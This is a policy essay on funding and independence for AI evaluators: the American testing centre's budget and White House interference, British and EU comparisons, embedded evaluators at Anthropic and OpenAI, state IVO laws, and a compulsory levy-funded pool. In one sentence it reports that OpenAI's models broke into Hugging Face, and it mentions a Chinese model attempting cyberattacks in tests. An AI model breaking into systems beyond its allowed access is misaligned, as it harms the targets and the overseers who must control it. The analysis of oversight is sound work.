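The 2025 budget figure comes from a vendor's blog post, Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, which gives the same amount for 2024. The staff figures and the 2027 request are in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, which does not count the centre's staff separately.

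Congress told NIST to spend at least $55m on AI research in 2026 and at most $10m on the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre also received half of a two-year, $10m loan from a federal fund for modernising technology.

The 2027 budget request would add $16m to a base of $11m and pay for 34 new posts. (A slide in Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) gives the total as $28m, not $27m.) NIST expected to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase and four without it. That is $4m per extra report, although the money would also pay for testing that never leads to a report. The number of reports also doesn't measure whether anyone used them.

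The administration proposed this increase while trying to shrink the rest of NIST. It had requested $832m for the whole agency for 2026, according to NIST's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Congress provided $1,184m, not counting projects requested by individual lawmakers. For 2027 the administration requested $854m, and a House draft proposed $1,025m on the same basis. But the House draft cut NIST's laboratory programmes, which include the centre, by 14%, so any increase for the centre would have to come out of other research.

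### The bill to authorise it

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would give the centre a basis in law and a fourth name. It would authorise $20m a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100m, then withdrew it. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously.

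The $20m is less than the administration requested. Transformer explains that House rules stopped the committee from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

Authorisation also doesn't guarantee funding. PRIA, which summarises legislation, notes that Congress would still have to appropriate the funds every year and that the section establishing the centre would expire after five years. The law would make the centre harder to abolish, but its budget would remain as exposed to yearly politics as the FDA budget behind the missed food inspections.

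### More money, less independence

The centre lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, reportedly in part because of the White House's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The director of NIST then took over temporarily.

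In early June officials told the centre to pause its public reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says the pause was to last while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. That order invites companies to give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release. It also assigns the Treasury and two security agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the results with AI developers and researchers, according to a letter to the White House from Budd (2026), a Republican senator. The letter asks the White House to let the centre publish where possible.

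The White House then became more involved in the centre's daily work. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who was one of the officials behind the pause in publishing. In November, an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The story relies on two anonymous former officials.

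The pause in publishing came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to The Wall Street Journal. A White House official said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI, citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Kratsios told Congress that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

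The coordination argument for the move is reasonable. The centre had apparently tested one of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the government restricted them, but Transformer concludes that the centre's findings had little influence. Officials working at the White House might be heard sooner, and some observers told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more money.

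Security is a weaker reason for the pause. A detailed account of how a model finds software flaws could help an attacker, but according to reports cited by Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, the centre also stopped publishing findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship in AI models. Those findings would be of little use to a hacker. The pause was also incomplete. In July NIST published a joint American and British assessment, which found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in tests. Its developer had made the model widely available, so a warning may have been worth the risk. But if officials can decide case by case which results to release, outsiders can't tell whether those officials are protecting the country or an American company.

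A bigger budget probably wouldn't have prevented any of this. Money limits how many models the centre can test and whom it can hire, but even if the centre had $27m, the White House could dismiss a director or hold back a report just as easily. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had also declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing scheme, despite an agreement it had reached after a lawsuit.

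### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute has a much larger budget than the American centre and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press puts the American centre's $10m at about an eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80m. Transformer says the British institute has almost six times the American centre's funding, but it includes the loan in the American figure, which implies a British budget of almost $90m.

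The British institute has no direct regulatory powers, so it too depends on companies' cooperation, yet it seems to get more done than the American centre. OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American centre. The British institute's larger budget probably helps, although the American centre may have reported flaws privately.

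The British institute is also close to its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and in 2025 it appointed an interim director who had worked for GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. A testing office can therefore still be useful when it works closely with the head of government, but this closeness does more harm if officials can also dismiss the office's head within days and stop its reports.

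British funding is also somewhat more predictable. The Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years at a time in spending reviews, whereas the American centre needs a new appropriation every year. The institute's parent department can still move money away from it between reviews.

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can require a company to hand over documents and give access to a general-purpose model. It can also restrict the model's sale and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. The AI Office is part of the Commission and draws on the EU's budget, which follows a seven-year plan but needs approval each year.

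Legal powers can partly make up for a small budget. An office that can demand access to a model doesn't have to stay on good terms with the company to get it. But it still needs people who can test the model and defend their findings against the company's lawyers.

### The budgets in proportion

Anthropic's revenue of $16.8bn in the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to $67.2bn a year, or about $7.7m an hour. Dividing the American centre's appropriation by the yearly figure gives

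$10m / $67.2bn = 0.015%.

The table does the same for other actual and proposed budgets:

| Budget | Yearly amount | Share of Anthropic's revenue | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American centre, 2026 appropriation | $10m | 0.015% | 1.3 hours |
| American centre, with the loan | $15m | 0.022% | 2 hours |
| American centre, 2027 request | $27m | 0.040% | 3.5 hours |
| British institute | About $80m | 0.12% | 10.4 hours |
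| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100m | 0.15% | 13 hours |

On the same revenue, the largest European fine would be about $2bn, or 25 times the British institute's yearly budget.

A testing office doesn't need to grow as fast as the companies it tests, because a model that earns twice as much doesn't necessarily take twice as long to test. The cost depends more on how many models there are and how hard it is to find out what they can do. But one company could pay even the withdrawn $100m without much effect on its prices, so affordability is a poor explanation for the size of these budgets.

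### Free access, credits and borrowed staff

Companies can help an underfunded testing office by giving it free access to a model, computing credits, or employees on loan. Each saves public money, but the company can withdraw its help.

Early access to a model matters most to testers. Anyone can pay to use a model after its release, but only the company can provide it earlier, switch off its safeguards or show its full chain of thought. If testers have no legal right to these things, a company that disliked their last report can give them less time or an older version next time. Even without a threat, testers who want to see the next model have a reason to be polite. A legal right of access, rather than a larger budget, would solve this problem.

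A testing office depends less on computing credits from companies as its own budget grows. Suppose a company gives an office credits worth $5m a year. If the office has $15m of its own, the credits make up a quarter of its resources, and losing them would mean cancelling many tests. If it has $80m, they make up about 6%, and it could refuse them or do without. Credits from several companies would be safer than from one, especially if the office published the amounts.

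In a secondment, a company lends an employee to the testing office and usually keeps paying the salary. This brings in knowledge that the government may not be able to buy. However, the employee expects to return to the company and may hesitate to embarrass a future boss. An office can reduce this conflict of interest by keeping seconded staff away from their own employer's models, but a very small office may have nobody else who understands those models.

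The terms on which companies help should at least be public. In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website that described the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

### What public money can and can't buy

The best argument for public funding is that a government office, unlike the auditors in Gujarat, doesn't need the companies it tests to hire it again. Government testers can also use classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers that no private firm could lawfully obtain, and share it with the agencies that would have to respond to an attack.

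Classified knowledge gives officials a reason to keep the results secret. A public office also has political superiors, who may want particular results. NIST justified the 2027 increase partly as a way to advance America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". An office with that goal may find it easier to criticise a Chinese model than an American one, even if no company pays it.

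Pay is another weakness. Most of the 34 posts in the 2027 request carry salaries of $143,913 or $169,279, while leading AI companies can pay experienced researchers several times as much. The obstacle is mainly the government's pay scales, since the 34 salaries total $4.9m a year and doubling them would use less than a third of the $16m increase. Obernolte's bill would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too. Hiring from AI companies brings in expertise, but Burns's dismissal shows that appointees can lose their posts because of which company they worked for.

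Britain already tests the same models as the United States, and the two offices have agreed to share their work, so it is reasonable to ask why the United States should pay for more testing. Some American officials also thought the June executive order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. Merging overlapping teams could save money without reducing the number of tests, but relying on Britain would leave American officials dependent on British priorities and on what Britain's secrecy rules let it share.

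On the incentive model, a $27m centre would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of a $5bn disaster by about half a percentage point. That seems achievable for an office that can find a serious flaw before a model's release, provided somebody then fixes the flaw or delays the model. The American centre can't require a fix or a delay, so more money without more authority could produce better tests that change very little. Obernolte has also drafted a broader bill with Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman. It would authorise $100m, move the centre out of NIST and put it in charge of licensing private auditors.

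## Outside evaluators of AI companies: who could pay them

Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill would license private auditors of AI companies, but someone would still have to pay the auditors. At present the companies largely decide who pays. In September 2026 Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, and said in the same announcement that the money should come from another source. OpenAI has chosen four organisations to examine its models, and at least one of them takes no payment for the work.

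### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators once tested AI models with whatever access and time the company allowed. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, first Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's.

According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's staff will test models and safeguards, observe models during training and speak directly to employees. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1bn in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because the pooled or government funding it would prefer doesn't exist yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and helps other businesses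 adopt AI, so a finding that Claude was unsafe could be awkward for it.

Anthropic has also given desks and company equipment to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models and raises money from donors. Anthropic promises in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR will publish its results, but the company can require METR to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

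Anthropic soon used this power on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The report gives METR's overall conclusions about the risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers know that evidence is missing but can't check the conclusions against it.

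METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic gave METR more access later that year, whereas a factory in Gujarat would probably have looked for another auditor. But METR is well known, and a company that has publicly promised independent evaluation would look bad if it dropped a critic.

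OpenAI announced its pilot with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16. The terms differ, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details Transluce's. Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no money from OpenAI for its six-week pilot, though OpenAI pays for the computing. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out, the recent high-profile incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved unreleased models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, and Transluce will tell the public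 which of its requests for access OpenAI refused.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

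Critics think this falls well short of what OpenAI promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such a delay is sensible for a security flaw, but without a firm deadline it would let OpenAI decide when problems become public.

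An evaluator's owners can also have a conflict of interest if an AI company might buy them out, because the prospect of a sale worth billions could influence an evaluator far more than any fee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks that Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is in effect doing contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn and that Goodfire turned it down.

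Changing who pays would solve only part of the problem. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI must still approve Transluce's staff, its access and some of what it publishes.

### Laws that create evaluators but no fund

American lawmakers have begun to regulate these evaluators, often under the name independent verification organizations, or IVOs. An IVO is a body, licensed or designated by a public authority, that assesses AI systems from outside the company. The table draws on Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*:

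| Law or bill | Status | Who must undergo assessment | Who approves the evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody | A state agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Nobody; a pilot with up to five evaluators | The state's consumer protection department |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | No agency named |
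| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every six months | The Commerce Department |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft (federal) | Published June 2026 | Developers of frontier models, twice a year | The American testing centre |

The survey by Kalkar and colleagues lists no fund to pay evaluators in any of these. Unless lawmakers add one, each company will probably choose and pay an approved evaluator.

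Illinois comes closest to dealing with payment, because it requires auditors to be "financially independent" of the companies they audit. If this only forbids auditors to own shares in a company, the company could still choose and pay its own auditor. A limit on how much of an auditor's income may come from one client would be stricter, but it could exclude auditors that work only for companies covered by the law, because there are few of them. An auditor that worked only for five such companies, in equal amounts, would get 20% of its income from each. A 15% limit would rule it out and favour large consulting firms with many other clients, such as Accenture.

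In California and Connecticut, a company can decline to hire an evaluator. In Connecticut, a company that passes an evaluation can use the result as evidence in civil lawsuits, which gives companies a reason to pay for one, but also to look for an evaluator who will pass them. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would protect evaluators from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. Small organisations might not dare to take on evaluations without this protection, but the protection would also remove one of the few penalties for careless work.

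New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets up an office for advanced AI inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The department already charges banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them. Charging AI developers the same way would pay for state officials, but it wouldn't by itself pay for outside evaluators.

### Leaving the bill with the company

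In the simplest design, the company being evaluated pays the evaluator, as Anthropic does with Accenture. The company can cut the budget whenever the contract ends, and it can influence the result by choosing the evaluator, as factories did in Gujarat and banks did with credit ratings. But this design needs no new law and can start immediately.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a financial firm to pay for a review by an outside expert, known as a "skilled person", and can appoint that expert itself. When it does, the firm doesn't choose its own reviewer, which removes much of the conflict of interest. An AI regulator with the same power could get an independent evaluation without collecting or holding any money. However, these reviews happen only when the regulator asks for one, so evaluators would have no steady income for hiring staff. Kalkar and colleagues would use these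 reviews for extra investigations rather than routine ones.

### Insurers

An insurer that covers an AI company's losses could pay for evaluations out of the premiums. Unlike the company, it would want to hear about a serious problem before the policy started, because it would have to pay for some of the damage.

But an insurer cares only about losses it covers. Suppose a policy pays out at most $500m, and an evaluation would lower the yearly chance of a $5bn disaster by one percentage point. The evaluation is worth $5m a year to the insurer and $50m to society, so the insurer would not pay $10m for it. Competition could reduce the budget further, since a company could move to an insurer that charged less and required less evaluation.

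*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments decide quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude, and that they buy AI only from companies with explicit cover for those risks. This would give more companies a reason to get insurance, and more insurers a reason to want an evaluation before providing it. It wouldn't help with the largest disasters, which Anthropic has warned could be more than the whole insurance industry can cover.

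### A regulator's own fund

A regulator could charge the companies fees and use the money to hire evaluators. The companies would no longer choose their evaluators, and the regulator could use its legal powers to act on the findings. But the legislature could lower the fees, and the head of the regulator could decline to spend them, much as the acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau declined to request money. Politicians could also influence which companies the regulator investigated and what it published.

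The Health Effects Institute, which studies the effects of air pollution, spreads this risk by taking money from both the American environmental regulator and the world's motor industry. Its research and review committees work independently of the sponsors and of each other, so neither sponsor decides whether a study is sound. A similar institute for AI would still be vulnerable if the government and the industry wanted the same result, for example because both hoped to stay ahead of Chinese competitors.

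### A trust that the company endows

Meta, the owner of Facebook, pays for its Oversight Board through a trust. Users can appeal to the board when Meta removes their posts or leaves other people's up. The trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and separate trustees must agree before anyone ends a contract. Meta initially gave the trust $130m, meant to last six years, and can't take the money back.

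That is about $21.7m a year. While the money lasts, Meta can't punish the board for an unwelcome decision by cutting its funding. But the board depends entirely on Meta for more money, which Meta adds periodically, most recently in 2026. The board therefore has more reason to please Meta as the trust's balance runs down.

An AI company could avoid this by giving enough at the start for investment income to cover the trust's spending. If the trust could safely spend 4% of its money each year, $1bn would provide $40m a year indefinitely. Anthropic already expects to invest that much over five years. It could give the money to independent trustees and let them choose the evaluators, without waiting for Congress. Anthropic would still decide how much to give, and the trust could do little if other companies refused to join or to let its evaluators in.

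### Donors

Evaluators funded by philanthropy don't have to rely on AI companies for money, and they can do work that no company would commission. But donors can stop giving at any time, and evaluators may avoid conclusions that would upset their donors. A donor may also care about only a few risks. Someone who worries mainly about human extinction, for example, may have little interest in whether an AI system screens job applicants fairly.

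The separation from the companies may also be less complete than it looks. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. If some of this went to AI evaluators, their budgets could rise and fall with Anthropic's share price.

### A compulsory pool

Kalkar and colleagues favour requiring AI companies to pay into a fund that chooses the evaluators itself. Their plan is unusually specific about how the money would move. Some of them work for AI evaluation organisations that might receive money from the fund.

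A fund administrator would collect the fees, choose evaluators and pay them. Neither AI companies nor evaluators would help govern the fund. A separate body would decide which evaluators qualify and check their work. A publicly accountable authority would approve the fund's budget and fees, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for the audit regulator PCAOB. An outside auditor would examine the fund's accounts every year.

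*Setting the fee.* Each company's fee would depend on how much work it was likely to create, based on factors such as how many families of models it had, how much it changed them and how hard they were to assess. A sliding scale would reduce the burden on smaller firms. Charging by workload is fair, but it would tempt companies to describe major updates as minor. Alternatively, the total budget could be based on the expected work and split among the companies in proportion to revenue. If the fund needed $50m and three companies had revenue of $60bn, $30bn and $10bn, they would pay $30m, $15m and $5m, and how they described their updates would not affect their shares. Companies would have to pay in advance, and the law would have to provide for unpaid bills, refunds and bankruptcies.

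*Dividing the money.* The plan has five accounts but no percentages. The amounts below are one possible division of $50m:

| Account | What it pays for | Illustrative amount |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | Planned evaluations | $30m |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests, urgent investigations and checks on repairs | $7.5m |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Training, reusable tests and grants to new evaluators | $5m |
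| Public reporting | Publishing combined results from many evaluations | $2.5m |
| Administration and oversight | Assigning work, security, appeals and accounts | $5m |

The protected reserve matters most for independence. The administrator would release this money in response to documented evidence or a known risk, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto the work it funds. Without a reserve, a serious incident late in the year might go uninvestigated because the budget was already committed. The reserve would also pay for the repeat tests that Gujarat left out when it adopted its reform.

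Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan that set out the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they needed. A committee whose members served fixed terms would reject bids that lacked the necessary expertise or security, then compare the prices of the rest. Otherwise the cheapest bidder could win by planning to do very little. Where several evaluators qualified, the committee would rotate the work or hold an open competition. A company could object that an evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, but it couldn't pick a replacement. Where the bids were about equally good, rotation or a lottery would be safer, because companies can try to persuade a committee that exercises judgement.

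The administrator would pay the evaluator in three stages: when it finished collecting data, when it delivered evidence that others could inspect, and when it submitted its final report. On a $1m contract, these payments might be $300,000, $300,000 and $400,000. The evaluator would get nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The administrator wouldn't see the findings, so it couldn't reward the ones it liked.

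Under staged payment, a company could delay the first payment by being slow to hand over data, and a small evaluator might run out of money before it could report. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, so that companies can't pass by withholding information. The fund should also pay for that finding in full, as completed work.

Whoever approves the fund's budget could cut it, and whoever appoints the committee could influence the committee's decisions. But a company could no longer drop an evaluator it disliked and pay another instead, which is the main advantage over the present system.

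### What a levy would raise

A levy of 0.1% on a company with $50bn in annual revenue would raise

0.001 × $50bn = $50m a year.

This compares with other evaluation and oversight budgets as follows:

| Budget | Yearly amount | The $50m levy as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| American testing centre, 2026 appropriation | $10m | 5 |
| Meta's Oversight Board, average over the first six years | $21.7m | 2.3 |
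| British AI Security Institute | About $80m | 0.6 |
| Anthropic's planned investment in embedded evaluation | At least $200m | 0.25 |

The 0.1% levy would cost Anthropic about $67m a year at its recent annual revenue rate of $67.2bn. The company plans to invest three times that, $200m a year, or about 0.3% of revenue. Anthropic could therefore hardly object that the levy was unaffordable, though part of the $200m would go to building up a new line of work rather than paying for finished evaluations.

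The $30m for core verification would pay the staff for roughly 30 assessments a year like Apollo's pilot, which took six people four months. That is two person-years of work, or $1m if each person costs $500,000 a year including overheads. Leading AI companies each release about six new models a year, so 30 assessments would cover every release from five companies. Computing would be extra, and it could cost more than the staff if evaluators had to run long tests on the most expensive models. OpenAI pays for computing in Transluce's pilot, and a law could require every company to do the same for evaluators it didn't choose.

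### Small firms, and large ones

A $1m assessment would cost a company with $50bn in revenue 0.002% of its revenue, but a start-up with $20m in revenue 5%. Under a 0.1% levy on revenue, the start-up would pay only $20,000 and larger companies would make up the difference. A pool is therefore easier on small firms than requiring each company to hire its own auditor. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER AI Act mostly avoid burdening small firms by covering only large developers.

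Funding would be harder if the system expanded. Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluations of AI in everyday use, such as a tutoring tool that a small company builds on another company's model. If 1,000 firms with $20m in revenue each needed a $50,000 review, the reviews would cost $50m but the firms' levies would raise only $20m. The large developers would have to pay more, or the fund would have to cover only uses where a mistake could do serious harm. The plan is closer to the second option, since it would let firms rely on their own testing or existing rules where the risk is low.

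A more serious weakness is that so few companies would pay into the pool. The PCAOB divides its fee among a great many listed companies, so one missed payment has little effect. If one AI company supplied 40% of a $50m fund and refused to pay for a year while it fought the levy in court, the fund would be $20m short. Payment in advance would reduce the shortfall, but the fund would also need a cash reserve well above the $7.5m in the example, which is meant for investigations.

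Companies can also influence the fund without touching its money, by persuading lawmakers to limit what evaluators look for. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1bn in damage. There is a reasonable case for starting with the worst dangers, but a fund that followed this definition might ignore a model that regularly caused less severe harm.

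### Too few evaluators

Thirty assessments on Apollo's scale would take 60 people a full year, five times as many people as METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI combined. Qualified people are scarce, and many have worked at AI companies or have friends there. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and company researchers may come to think alike and so overlook the same risks.

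A large fund created now might mostly raise the salaries of existing evaluators. But a small, unpredictable budget keeps the field small, because few people will train for a job that may disappear when a pilot ends. The plan is to pay for training from the start, certify individual evaluators for particular kinds of work, and add requirements as reliable methods become available. Most of the bodies it needs, including the fund administrator and the certifiers, don't exist yet. Illinois's first compulsory audits are little more than a year away, so they will probably begin before any of this is ready.

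### The cost of waiting

If an evaluation takes four months and a company releases a model every two months, the company must either wait or release models that outside evaluators haven't finished checking. If a new model would add 10% to a company's annual revenue of $50bn, each month of delay would cost it about $417m in sales, more than eight times its yearly levy of $50m. Companies are therefore likely to fight harder over the timetable than over the levy.

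Annual audits, as in Illinois, needn't delay any release, but a company could bring out half a dozen models between one audit and the next. Embedded evaluators offer a better compromise because they can start while a model is still in training. Bodkin and colleagues go further, proposing audits that halt development that depends on AI's work until staff can explain that work without help from AI. These deliberate delays would be hard to defend if the evaluators were too few or too slow to examine the work promptly.

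A law could give evaluators a deadline, like the ones the FDA accepts in return for drug companies' fees. The countdown should pause whenever a company is late handing over evidence, because otherwise the company could get its model released by delaying until the deadline passed.
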